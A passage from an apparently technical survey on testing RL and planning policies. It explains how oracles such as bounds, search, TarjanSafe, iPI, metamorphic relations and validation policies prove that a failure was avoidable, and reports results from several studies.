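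Defining bugs by averages also makes them very common. V* is the best result any policy can achieve, and a neural network will rarely match it exactly, so it falls slightly short in nearly every state. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) took policies that succeeded in 93 to 99 per cent of runs and trained challengers on records of their test runs. They counted every starting state from which the challenger earned more as a bug, and found an average of 2,518 per task in two hours of testing. In Mountain Car, the original policy averaged −129.8 and the challengers −128.2, and arriving a single step sooner was enough to count as a bug. The method can ignore gaps up to a threshold δ, but they set δ to zero throughout. Setting it higher requires deciding how many wasted steps matter.

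When the environment is random, a single run is weak evidence of a policy's average score. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a game in which an agent can pick up a key, then collects apples, and finally reaches a door. The apples are worth either 10 or 100 points in total, depending on chance. This difference is much larger than the reward for opening the door, so an agent that ignores the key on a lucky run outscores one that uses it to open the door on an unlucky run.

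He et al. deal with this by running both policies five times from each starting state and applying a statistical test. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they found 1,739 bugs without random disturbances and 88 with random wind. Part of the drop comes from the extra runs, since each starting state now takes ten instead of two. At its 5 per cent significance level, the test can also wrongly flag up to one in twenty starting states where the two policies are equally good.

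### Hindsight and hidden information

An agent that has to call a coin toss can win at most half the time on average, but a policy that already knows the result always wins. Every real policy falls short of that policy by 0.5, and this shortfall is not evidence of a bug. A driver who knew when a pedestrian was about to step out could likewise drive at full speed on all other days and never hit anyone. V* must therefore be the best value among policies that learn about random events only when they happen.

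*Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) explains that a policy that can "see the future" gives an upper limit, often a loose one, on what any real policy can earn. If π comes close to this limit, its gap to the optimal policy must be small. A policy that falls well short may or may not have a bug, because the limit may be loose.

Fixing the random seed to make a test repeatable can lead a tester to judge a policy with hindsight. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni et al., 2025) defines a test as a state together with the key that determines all the simulator's randomness. A test is solvable if some sequence of actions passes it, and the method keeps only tests that at least one of a set of policies has passed. This removes impossible tasks. But with a fixed seed, a coin toss always comes up the same way. If one policy calls heads and another calls tails, one of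 them will pass, so the test counts as solvable even though the policy that failed made no mistake. Repeating the test with many different seeds would show that both win half the time.

Researchers who generate training environments use the same gap, which they call regret. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train an agent on mazes that an adversary builds. An adversary that tries only to lower the agent's reward will wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues therefore add a second agent and reward the adversary for the difference between the two agents' scores. If a maze has no solution, both agents fail and the adversary gets no reward, so it has an incentive to build mazes that are hard but solvable.

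Their estimate of regret subtracts the first agent's average result from the second agent's best. In a random environment, luck alone can make this difference positive. For example, if each agent calls four coin tosses, the second agent has a 94 per cent chance of winning at least one, while the first wins 50 per cent of its tosses on average. The estimated regret therefore averages 0.44, although the agents are equally good.

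Regret can also expose a policy that is competent but has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A policy that always heads for the corner gets a good average reward. An adversary that maximizes regret will move the cheese, because a policy that goes to the cheese then does much better than one that goes to the corner.

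Facts that the agent cannot observe cause the same trouble as future events. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent earns 1 for finding it and −1 for missing it. A policy that knows which maze it is in always earns 1. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other, and an agent that turns at random has an average regret of 1 in each. Without knowing which maze it is in, no policy can get its average regret over the two below 1. Beukman and colleagues call this irreducible regret, and show that an adversary can keep choosing such mazes even when the agent has nothing left to learn from them. A fuzzer that looks for the largest gap would probably keep choosing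 them too.

A fair test of the policy therefore compares it only with policies that receive the same observations. Including policies with more information tests the whole system, sensors included. If some of those policies know what is behind the parked van, the crash at 20 m/s counts as avoidable, but the car would need another sensor to get that knowledge, which retraining the policy would not provide.

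## How can a planner or search prove that a failure was avoidable?

To prove that a state is a bug, a tester has to show that some other policy does better from there. Steinmetz and colleagues call this the bug confirmation problem, and solving it exactly can take as much work as solving the task itself. If the test measures plan cost, the tester needs the cost of an optimal plan. If the test only checks whether the policy reaches the goal, the tester needs to know whether any plan exists. Developers often train a policy because planning takes too long on their tasks, so an oracle that had to solve every task would leave little need for the policy.

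A single better plan proves that a state is a bug, but ruling out a bug is usually harder because it requires showing that no better plan exists. Practical oracles therefore confirm some bugs and leave the other states undecided.

### What bounds on the best result can prove

Planning researchers have many quick ways to estimate V*(s), the cost of the best plan from state s. An optimistic bound h(s) is never higher than V*(s). For a delivery robot, the straight-line distance to the goal is an optimistic bound because no route is shorter. A pessimistic bound H(s) is never lower than V*(s). The cost of any known plan is a pessimistic bound because the best plan costs no more. So h(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ H(s), and running the policy from s gives its cost, V^π(s).

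Steinmetz and colleagues asked whether such bounds can confirm a bug without a plan better than the policy's. They cannot, and for costs the proof has two cases:

- **H(s) is lower than V^π(s).** Since V*(s) is no higher than H(s), it is also lower than V^π(s). The state is a bug, with a gap of at least V^π(s) − H(s).
- **H(s) is equal to or higher than V^π(s).** The policy's own cost then lies between h(s) and H(s), so V*(s) may be equal to it. The policy may be optimal, and the bounds prove nothing against it.

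An optimistic bound, such as the straight-line distance to a goal, can rule out a bug but cannot prove one. Suppose the robot's policy takes 12 steps and the straight-line distance is 7. The best route might take 7 steps or 12, depending on where the walls are. If someone finds an 11-step route, the state is a bug whatever the straight-line distance is. If the straight-line distance were also 12, the policy's route would have to be optimal.

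Comparing the state with another one, s₀, does not get round this. Suppose the policy's cost rises from s₀ to s by more than the optimal cost can have risen. The optimal cost can have risen by at most H(s) − h(s₀), so the condition is

V^π(s) − V^π(s₀) > H(s) − h(s₀)

which rearranges to

V^π(s) > H(s) + (V^π(s₀) − h(s₀))

The bracket is never negative, because h(s₀) is no higher than the cost of any plan from s₀. V^π(s) is therefore higher than H(s), and H(s) alone would have been enough to confirm the bug. The same rearrangement applies if the optimal cost falls by more than the policy's cost does, so an oracle that compares two states needs some other fact about how they are related.

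### Looking for a better plan

Steinmetz and colleagues built two oracles that search for a better plan than the policy's. One passes the policy's plan to Aras, an existing tool that tries to reduce a plan's cost. If Aras finds a lower-cost plan, the starting state is a bug. The other, Lookahead, tries every sequence of two actions from the test state and then runs the policy from there. If any of these runs has a lower cost than the policy's original run, or reaches the goal when the original run did not, the state is a bug.

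The experiments used ASNets, neural network policies that each learn to solve all tasks of one type, or domain. An ASNet takes at least 0.2 seconds to choose an action, so a run of 100 steps takes at least 20 seconds. Lookahead stops at two steps because, with five actions available in each state, even that depth can require 25 such runs, or more than eight minutes, for one test state.

Two further oracles work only where actions can be undone. The fuzzer reaches every test state by legal actions from an initial state that the policy can solve. If those actions can be undone, a plan exists from every test state, so any failure to reach the goal is a bug. If each action also has an inverse, the robot can walk back to where the fuzzer's last walk began and follow the policy from there. Suppose the policy needs 10 steps from that point and 15 from a test state three steps away. Walking back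 first gives a 13-step plan, which is shorter than the policy's, so the test state is a bug.

The table shows the average percentage of test states that the oracles confirmed as bugs, separately for runs that failed to reach the goal and runs that reached it. For the failed runs, "All bugs" is the true percentage of test states that are bugs. It is 100 by definition in domains where actions can be undone, and Steinmetz and colleagues wrote special programs to compute it for the other domains.

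| Domain | Failed: Lookahead | Failed: All bugs | Succeeded: Lookahead | Succeeded: Aras | Succeeded: Any oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 65.3 | 100 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 56.5 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 0.5 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Floortile | 0.7 | 4.6 | 33.7 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Gripper | – | – | 15.2 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Satellite | 88.2 | 100 | 70.5 | 37.4 | 74.9 |
| Scanalyzer | 40.7 | 100 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 16.3 |
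| Spanner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage | 88.5 | 100 | 13.9 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Transport | 97.8 | 100 | 37.1 | 48.6 | 48.8 |
| VisitAll | 19.8 | 100 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 23.1 |

Counting failures alone can be very misleading, as results from the Spanner domain show. A worker walks down a one-way corridor and must collect enough spanners along the way to finish the job. A worker who has passed too many spanners without picking them up can no longer finish. The policy failed from about 98 per cent of the test states, but none of those failures was avoidable. In Matching Blocksworld and Floortile, at least 95 per cent of the failures were unavoidable.

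The fuzzer partly caused this. It was set to favour states where the policy does badly, and it stored any state it reached from which the policy failed. Turning that setting off in Matching Blocksworld raised the share of goal-reaching bugs among all test states from 1.1 to 5.9 per cent. But the setting helped a great deal in domains without dead ends. In Satellite, for example, it raised the share from 16.9 to 85.7 per cent.

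For the successful runs, the true share of states that are bugs is unknown because optimal planning was infeasible on most of these tasks. In Scanalyzer, the oracles confirmed 16 per cent of the states as bugs, but the policy may have been optimal from anywhere between none and all of the others. The oracle that returns to an earlier state never confirmed more than 5 per cent, because going back is rarely the better choice.

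An ordinary planner can also look for a plan where the policy found none. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) use enforced hill climbing, a fast method that repeatedly searches for a state that seems closer to the goal. With newer ASNets and a different set of tasks, it confirmed as bugs 99 per cent of the failed states in Rovers, 65 per cent in Transport, 27 per cent in Blocksworld and none in Floortile. Actions in Blocksworld can be undone, so all the failed states there should be bugs, and the planner missed nearly three quarters of them.

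Sievers and colleagues prove that if one state on a run is a bug, every earlier state on that run is a bug too. For example, if the policy takes 9 steps from a state where 6 would do, then two steps earlier it takes 11 where 8 would do. Finding the faulty decision therefore takes further work.

### Steering a policy into an unsafe state

Jain and colleagues built a pipeline that finds this decision for safety failures. It searches for a run that ends in a forbidden state, checks which states on that run were safe, and picks out the faults. Their 13 domains include versions of Blocksworld, control problems such as balancing a pole, and a truck that must not drive past the end of a line. In most of the domains, an action can have several outcomes, such as when the truck's brakes may fail.

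They call the first stage fuzzing, but it does not mutate stored inputs. Like adaptive stress testing, it chooses the environment's events, though it ignores how likely they are:

1. Pick a random initial state.
2. List all the states that the policy could be in one step later, given the possible outcomes of its action. If one of them is forbidden, end the run there.
3. Otherwise, estimate how far each state is from being forbidden, and continue from the closest. If several are equally close, look another step ahead, and keep going until one state is closest.
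4. Repeat from step 2 until the policy enters a forbidden state or there is nothing left to explore.

The distance estimate measures how far the numbers in a state are from meeting the failure condition. If the truck fails on reaching position 31, its distance at position 26 is 5. The fuzzer adds up the distances when several conditions must all hold, and takes the smallest when any one is enough. The estimate for the truck ignores speed, so it rates a truck parked at 28 as closer to failure than one moving fast at 26. Looking several steps ahead reduces this error, because the fast truck soon passes 28.

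Jain and colleagues ran each version of the fuzzer 1,000 times on every benchmark. In Blocksworld, no version found an unsafe run. The control problems are deterministic, so the fuzzer had no outcomes to choose and all versions behaved identically. In all other domains, choosing outcomes by the distance estimate found more unsafe runs than choosing them at random. Unlimited lookahead found the most but took by far the most time.

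The Blocksworld result does not prove that those policies were safe. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues later trained sets of decision trees to imitate the neural policies. These copies were unsafe from about 1 per cent of initial states in two versions of Blocksworld. If the originals had been unsafe as often, 1,000 random starts would have included about ten unsafe ones. The originals were therefore probably safer than the copies, unless the fuzzer repeatedly chose outcomes that did not lead to failure.

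### Deciding whether a state is safe

The next stage takes a state from an unsafe run and asks whether any policy could have stayed safe from there. One approach gives each state a value, with 1 meaning unsafe. Forbidden states start at 1 and all others at 0, and the algorithm repeats the update

V(s) ← the minimum over actions of the maximum over outcomes of V(next state)

A state's value becomes 1 only when every available action has at least one outcome with value 1. The other states must start at 0, because harmless states in a loop would otherwise keep a value of 1 forever.

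Value iteration applies this update to every state, and it nearly always ran out of memory. LRTDP, an older planning algorithm that Jain and colleagues adapted, makes repeated trial runs from the state in question and updates only the states it reaches.

TarjanSafe, which they designed for this purpose, tries to build a safe policy directly. It tries the actions in a state one at a time and follows every possible outcome of each. As an example, take a warehouse robot that must not fall off an icy ramp:

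| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A, junction | Take the ramp | B |
| | Enter the bay | C |
| B, icy ramp | Brake | X or C |
| C, loading bay | Reverse out | B or D |
| | Drive through | D |
| D, corridor | Drive on | A or C |
| X, fallen off | – | – |

Starting from A, TarjanSafe proceeds as follows:

1. It tries the ramp and gets to B. The only action there is to brake, which may lead to X. B is therefore unsafe, and TarjanSafe stores this result.
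2. It returns to A and tries the bay, which leads to C. Reversing out of the bay may lead to B. TarjanSafe already knows that B is unsafe, so it rejects this action without searching B again.
3. It tries driving through to D. From D, the robot can get only to A or C, and the search is still working on both. There is nothing new to explore, so D is safe provided that A and C are.
4. C now has an action that works, and so does A. The search began at A, so the result no longer depends on any unfinished state. A is safe.

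The result of step 3 holds, although the reasoning may look circular. The search has found a policy that enters the bay, drives through and drives on, and every possible outcome of those actions is A, C or D. The robot can therefore move among these three states forever without reaching B or X.

TarjanSafe stores only A as safe, because its verdicts on C and D depended on A while the search was still running. It detects when a cycle is complete by using a method that Robert Tarjan published in 1972 for finding groups of states that can all reach one another.

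This caution can make TarjanSafe very slow. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes a task with layers of two states. Each state in a layer can lead to both states in the next, and the last layer leads back to the start. TarjanSafe cannot store any of these states as safe until it has finished with the start, so it follows every path separately. With 30 layers, there are only 62 states but more than a billion paths.

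Their replacement, iPI, begins with a fixed first choice of action in each state and switches to the next action when it finds an unsafe outcome. It explores each state at most once per pass and permanently marks the states in which every action fails. It stops when a pass finds nothing unsafe or when it has marked the starting state. Every pass before the last marks at least one more state, so there can't be more passes than states. iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier benchmarks, but it scaled exponentially better on safe states in a version of the game *Flappy Bird*.

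An even simpler algorithm works backwards from the forbidden states, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of transitions. But it ran out of memory while listing the forbidden states. Some of these tasks have 80 variables, each with dozens of possible values, so there are far too many forbidden states to list.

### Walking back along the failed run

Suppose that the policy under test starts in the loading bay and makes this run:

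C (reverse out) → D (drive on) → A (take the ramp) → B (brake) → X

The last stage works backwards from X. B is unsafe, so the decision there cannot be a fault. A is safe, but taking the ramp leads to B, so that decision is a fault. At D, driving on leads to A or C, which are both safe, so that decision is not a fault. At C, reversing out could have led to B, so that decision is also a fault. A tester who looked only at what happened would have missed it, because on this run the robot reached D instead.

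Working backwards lets the search reuse its results. By the time it gets to C, it has already found that B is unsafe and A is safe.

Jain and colleagues tested the safety algorithms on up to 1,000 states from each benchmark's unsafe runs. The algorithms decided almost all of these states in a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was the fastest overall, but LRTDP was slightly more effective in the hardest cases, which required proving that no safe policy existed.

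Limiting the search to policies that differ from the one under test in only one or two decisions per run confirmed far fewer bugs and was no more efficient overall, although it was expected to save time.

TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of whole runs, and usually exactly one. In most of the remaining runs, it probably found none because the search did not finish. Cascioli and colleagues report that in 12 of the 13 domains a safe policy exists from every initial state. Every unsafe run in those domains must therefore contain a fault. In the remaining domain, a truck may slide past its packages on an icy road whatever it does, so some runs may contain no fault. In Cascioli and colleagues' own experiments, fault analysis ran out of memory on the largest version of this domain.

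### Why safety was cheaper to check than cost

Steinmetz and colleagues needed hours to get a meaningful result on plan cost, while Jain and colleagues decided most states in under a second. The two groups used different tasks and policies, so the comparison is not controlled, but there are good reasons to expect a large difference.

To prove that a policy's plan costs too much, the search has to find a cheaper plan that reaches the goal. To prove that a safety failure was avoidable, it only has to find a cycle that avoids forbidden states, whether or not it reaches the goal. Jain and colleagues found that TarjanSafe often discovered such a cycle quickly. According to Schmalz and Jain, when a state was unsafe, the search rarely had to go deep before every action had failed. The policy's speed also matters, because Lookahead runs a slow neural network many times for each test state, whereas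 TarjanSafe, with no limit on changed decisions, never needs to run the policy.

Part of the saving comes from checking only whether the agent could have stayed safe, and not whether it could also have reached its goal. A truck that parks forever is safe, so TarjanSafe may classify a crash as avoidable because the truck could have stayed where it was, even if it couldn't have made its delivery without risk. Cascioli and colleagues accept that reaching a goal sometimes requires behaviour that is unsafe in the strict sense that it carries some risk. For example, anyone who crosses a road risks being hit by a meteorite. Where every useful policy takes some such risk, correcting a fault may make no sense.

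### What the proof depends on

TarjanSafe needs a model of the environment that lists every possible outcome of every action. A simulator that returns one outcome at a time can show that the robot may fall off the ramp, but not that it can never fall in the corridor. If the model leaves out an outcome, the search may classify an unsafe state as safe and wrongly attribute an unavoidable failure to the policy.

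A simulator is enough when each action has only one outcome. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that tries sequences of actions in the simulator. If a sequence reaches the goal safely, the task was possible.

The search also assumes full observability, so the safe policy it finds may depend on information that the robot's sensors do not provide.

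Finally, the search has to be able to finish. In favorable cases, TarjanSafe and iPI examine only a small part of the state space, but the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. With continuous variables such as position and speed, there may be infinitely many states, and Cascioli and colleagues note that fault analysis may then never end. They still found faults in all three of their continuous control problems.

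## Can comparing runs or policies stand in for a proof?

Comparing two runs can sometimes prove that a failure was avoidable, even when the tester's search never finishes or the tester has no full model of the task. If a policy gets through heavy traffic but crashes after the tester removes one of the cars, it could have avoided the crash by driving as it did before. This proof holds only if the second situation is easier and neither result was luck.

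### Failing an easier version of the task

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, turned this idea into a test oracle. They call a state s′ a relaxation of s if, for every policy that starts from s, there is a policy that starts from s′ and avoids failure whenever the first one does. Let V be the probability of avoiding failure. If the policy π does worse from s′ than from s, then

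V^π(s′) < V^π(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ V*(s′)

The tester observes the first inequality. The second holds because no policy beats the best one, and the third holds because s′ is easier than s. So the tester can conclude, without knowing V*, that π does worse from s′ than the best policy would, which makes s′ a bug.

In their Highway game, a car drives along a two-lane road among faster and slower traffic. Suppose π avoids a crash in 95 per cent of runs from s. The tester removes a car ahead, and π now avoids a crash in only 80 per cent of runs, perhaps because it speeds up on the open road and hits the next car. A policy that drove as if the missing car were still there would avoid a crash in 95 per cent of runs. The new state is therefore a bug with a gap of at least 15 percentage points.

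This argument works because the other cars in Highway keep a constant speed and never change lanes. In a simulator where drivers react to each other, removing a slow car may let the car behind it accelerate into the policy's path, which could make s′ harder than s.

When π fails from a test state, the oracle creates up to 500 slightly harder versions of that state, for example by adding a car at a safe distance, and runs π from them. If π succeeds from any of them, the original failure was avoidable. The changes have to be small, because a policy that crashes in light traffic will rarely get through a traffic jam. When π succeeds from the test state, an extended version of the oracle creates easier versions and checks whether π fails from any of them.

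Eniser and colleagues use two oracles to handle randomness. One estimates each probability from 50 runs. The other is faster and compares single runs with the same random seed, but a decision that fails with one seed may still be right on average. In Lunar Lander, 98 per cent of the bugs that the faster oracle reported also passed a check based on 50 runs per state.

Highway is small enough for an exact oracle. In 24 hours of testing, the 50-run oracle reported 553 bugs on average and the exact oracle 589. With single runs, they reported 71 and 80. The single-run figures are much lower because π happened to succeed in its one run from many of the faulty states. A simpler rule, which reports a bug if π fails after changing its first action in the easier version, found only about 40 of the 80. In Lunar Lander, Eniser and colleagues used search to check the failures and found that at least half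 were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a bug would have at least doubled the number of bugs reported.

The 50-run oracle can raise false alarms because it reports a bug as soon as π fails less often in any harder version, without a significance test. Suppose that π fails in 10 per cent of runs from the test state and from every harder version, and that 5 of the 50 runs from the test state fail. Each harder version then has a 43 per cent chance of showing fewer than 5 failures, so with 500 attempts a false alarm is almost certain. The oracle's totals for Highway are close to the exact ones, but the two oracles may have reported different states.

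The relations in the other two games are based on intuition about physics. Eniser and colleagues lower the ground in Lunar Lander to give the craft more time, and smooth the terrain in BipedalWalker. Both changes probably make the task easier. But a stride that keeps the robot upright on rough ground might not on smooth ground, so the third inequality is an assumption here.

Gimitest, a testing tool by Gross and colleagues, lets testers apply this method to other tasks. It wraps the two functions that most simulators provide, one to reset the environment and one to advance it by a step, and runs the tester's code before and after each. That code can change the state and check the result, but the tester has to supply the relation. For Cart Pole, Gross and colleagues made the task easier by reducing the pole's initial angle, and found over 100 cases where the policy balanced the pole from the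 larger angle but failed from the smaller one.

A smaller starting angle isn't always easier, though. A pole that leans right while swinging left may slow down as it approaches the vertical. If it starts closer to the vertical and is swinging just as fast, it goes past and falls to the left unless the cart catches it. If all these starts were close to upright, a good policy could probably have balanced the pole from any of them, but that is a separate argument from comparing angles.

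### Deriving the relation from a model

In classical planning, software can derive such relations from the description of the task. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, use a dominance function D, which limits how much the best plan costs from two states can differ. With V as cost, so that lower is better,

D(s, s′) ≤ V*(s) − V*(s′)

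This supplies the extra fact about two states that an oracle based only on bounds lacks. Rearranging it, and using the fact that the policy's plan from s costs at least V*(s), gives

V*(s′) ≤ V*(s) − D(s, s′) ≤ V^π(s) − D(s, s′)

If the policy's plan from s′ costs more than the right-hand side, s′ is a bug.

Suppose a delivery robot's policy takes 10 steps from s. If D is 3, the best plan from s′ takes at most 7 steps. A policy that takes 9 steps from s′ therefore has a bug there, even though it took fewer steps than from s. The method also works when s′ is not easier than s. If D is −2, s′ may be up to 2 steps harder, so the best plan from s′ takes at most 12 steps, and a policy that takes 13 has a bug.

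To compute D, the software divides the task's variables into small groups, such as the position of one package. Within each group, it works out how much better one set of values is than another by checking whether every useful move from the worse values has an equally good counterpart from the better ones. It does this once per task, and D for any two states is then the sum of the results for each group.

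Eisenhut and colleagues built two kinds of oracle on this. One generates up to ten states that each differ from the test state in a single variable, runs the policy from each, and applies the test above. The other stores the lowest known upper bound on the plan cost for every state that comes up during testing. Whenever it finds a better bound for one state, it uses D to improve the bounds for others, which can reveal that a state tested earlier was a bug. It can also take bounds from a search.

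They tried the oracles on the ASNet policies that Steinmetz and colleagues had tested. The table shows the percentage of test states that each oracle confirmed as bugs. "Search alone" tries to improve the policy's plan, or looks for a new plan if the policy found none.

| Domain | Search alone | Altered states | Stored bounds | Stored bounds, short search | Stored bounds, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
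| Gripper | 84.1 | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 54.5 | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 58.1 |
| Transport | 35.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.4 |
| Storage | 32.6 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Floortile | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

Comparison alone did nearly as well as search in Satellite, but found very little in Storage and nothing in Matching Blocksworld. Its main advantage is speed. In Transport, Scanalyzer and Blocksworld, the best search-based oracles took more than half an hour to overtake the oracle with stored bounds and a short search. Using altered states worked badly, partly because each one needs a new run of a slow ASNet.

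Each bug in the table is proven, because D follows from the model and the actions are deterministic. But Eisenhut and colleagues need a complete description of the task, while Eniser and colleagues need only a simulator and a person who knows what makes the task easier.

### A second policy as the judge

Driving simulators such as CARLA rarely come with a planning model, and it can be hard to say which of two traffic scenes is easier. Kang and colleagues therefore use a validation policy, a second policy that they trained independently. They count a failure only if the validation policy completes the same test.

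The validation policy for each task is the one that failed least often in random tests. The table compares its failure rate with that of the policy under test. The last column shows the share of tests in the random testing campaigns that both ended in failure and passed the validation check.

| Task | Policy under test | Validation policy | Validated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1.1% | 0% | 0.91% |
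| BipedalWalker | 1.6% | 0% | 1.81% |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 2.5% | 6.61% |

In a deterministic task such as Mountain Car, if the validation policy reaches the flag, that proves the other policy could have reached it too, by taking the same actions from the same starting state. The validation policy doesn't have to be good in general, since one success is enough.

In a random task, the validation policy may succeed where the policy under test fails only because it was lucky. Suppose every policy has a 50 per cent chance of crashing from some state in CARLA, whatever it does. In a quarter of tests from that state, the policy under test will crash and the validation policy will succeed, so the check will wrongly count those crashes as avoidable. Repeated runs would correct this, but they take a lot of computation in CARLA.

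Kang and colleagues call their check conservative. This is true for deterministic tasks, where the check can only err by discarding real bugs. If both policies brake too late for cyclists, the check discards every crash with a cyclist. Policies trained in the same simulator may well share such weaknesses.

The failure rate of 2.5 per cent does not show how many bugs the check loses, because it comes from random tests. The relevant tests are those where the first policy failed, and these are probably harder for the second policy too. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of the loss in random testing. If the check had discarded a large share of the failures, the validated rate would be well below the failure rate of the policy under test. The validated rate is slightly lower in two tasks and slightly higher in the third, and chance could explain all three differences, since the original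 rates come from about 1,000 tests each. The check may discard far more of a fuzzer's failures, because a fuzzer searches for harder tests.

Using several validation policies misses fewer bugs than using one. Betten and colleagues keep only tests that at least one policy in a set passes, and score each test by the share of policies that fail it. With five policies, a test that only one passes scores 0.8, the maximum. This favours hard tests with a known solution, but a test that one policy passes by luck while the other four fail also gets the maximum score.

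A planner like the one Mehta and colleagues run in the simulator can also replace the second policy, and it can detect failures that all the trained policies share. If the planner finds no safe plan, as when a pallet blocks every path through a warehouse, their tool, AIProbe, attributes the failure to the environment. But the planner searches only to a fixed depth, so it may miss a safe plan, and AIProbe would then wrongly attribute the agent's failure to the environment.

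### Robots that move differently

Recent metamorphic tests of robots compare runs without ranking the tasks by difficulty. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Benchmarks for such models usually use a symbolic oracle, which checks the positions of the robot and the objects. To pass "pick up the apple", for instance, the robot has to hold the apple at least 2 centimetres up for five frames in a row. It passes even if its arm knocked something over on the way.

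Valle and colleagues started from 1,864 simulated runs that had passed the symbolic check, and changed each one in five ways:

- They replaced the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick".
- They added an irrelevant object 10 centimetres from the target.
- They changed the brightness of the light.
- They negated the instruction ("don't pick the apple").
- They moved the target.

The first three changes should leave the path of the robot's hand much the same. Negation should change it, and moving the target should change it roughly in proportion to the move. They compared paths using the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, with neither turning back. They repeated the analysis with three thresholds for this distance. The table shows how many of the 9,320 changed runs each oracle flagged.

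| Threshold | Symbolic oracle only | Metamorphic relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m (strict) | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m (medium) | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m (lenient) | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The failures that only the symbolic oracle found were mostly unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order. Those that only the metamorphic relations found were mostly collisions, unsteady movements and needlessly long paths. These categories come from a sample of 192 flagged runs. Two experts watched videos of the runs and described why the robot had failed, on the assumption that it had.

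The number of violations is weak evidence about the robots, because it largely follows from the choice of thresholds. Valle and colleagues set the three thresholds near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. If every relation required a distance below the threshold, about 80, 50 and 20 per cent of pairs would violate it. The actual figures are 77, 48 and 25 per cent.

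A violation also doesn't prove a bug, because the task doesn't require the robot to reach for the apple along the same path every time. An extra object 10 centimetres from the apple may even be a good reason to take a different path. Valle and colleagues accept that violations indicate only potential faults. Running the original test twice would give a useful baseline, since some of these models may move differently each time even if nothing has changed.

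The same experiment contains better evidence of avoidable failures. Every original run passed the symbolic check, but 4,295 of the changed runs, or 46 per cent, failed it. If the only change was a synonym or dimmer light, the movements that worked in the original run should have worked again, so the robot could almost certainly have done the task. This applies Eniser and colleagues' argument to whether the robot succeeds instead of how it moves. The argument does not cover the runs with a negated instruction or a moved target, because those changes alter the task.

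Checking each step of a task is another way to catch what a final check misses. *MANGO* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes such checks automatically. Over 2,814 runs, their verdicts agreed with the symbolic oracle 91 per cent of the time. Some disagreements were procedural failures that the symbolic oracle had missed, and others came from errors in the generated checks. One check used an object's height above the floor to judge whether the robot had lifted it, although the object started on a table. After the researchers corrected this, the checks identified the first failed step in all 96 failed runs on one benchmark and in 70 per cent of 240 failed runs on another. However, they do not show whether the robot could have done better.

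### Shorter routes found by accident

In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) look for runs that succeed but take too long. The agents search simulated homes for objects such as a bed or a toilet. The researchers make one of four changes that should not help the agent: they send it towards a different object for the first quarter of the run, replace one of its actions, narrow its field of view, or alter the lighting and materials. If the agent then needs fewer steps, its original route was not optimal. In one home, an agent took 367 steps to find the toilet, but only 113 after a detour.

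On average, 31.9 per cent of the tests revealed a shorter route, compared with 27.3 per cent for the best of six other methods. If the simulator is deterministic, each of these results proves that a shorter route existed, because the agent could have made the same movements in the original run. The starting state is therefore a bug when measured by plan cost.

But the agent does not know where the toilet is, so it has to search, and a search can be short by luck. If an agent searched the rooms in random order, any change that shuffled the order, even an irrelevant one, would make the second search shorter about half the time. Changing the lighting and materials revealed a shorter route in 37 per cent of tests. Luck could produce a higher rate than that, so the rate alone is not evidence of bad planning.

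Some of the changes also made the object easier to see. In one example, dimming the light cut the steps an agent took to find a bed from 149 to 44, and Wu and colleagues explain that the bed stood out better from its surroundings. Similarly, a narrower field of view made a chair fill more of the picture. For an agent that relies on a camera, such a change cannot be treated as irrelevant or as making the task harder, so the shorter run does not show that the agent planned badly with the original picture.

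Averaging over many homes would separate luck from bad planning. For example, reversing the agent's turn at the tenth step might shorten its searches on average. If so, the agent could have made the opposite turn without knowing anything more about the home. A policy with the same information would then do better, and the long searches would be partly due to bad planning.

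## What do the failures found, or finding none, tell a developer?

A developer can use the failures a fuzzer finds to retrain the policy or to build a monitor that warns of future failures. Kang and colleagues tried both on BipedalWalker, using only crashes that had passed their validation check. Retraining helped less than the headline figures suggest, since in random testing three of the six retrained policies crashed less often than the original and the other three crashed more often.

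### Retraining on recorded crashes

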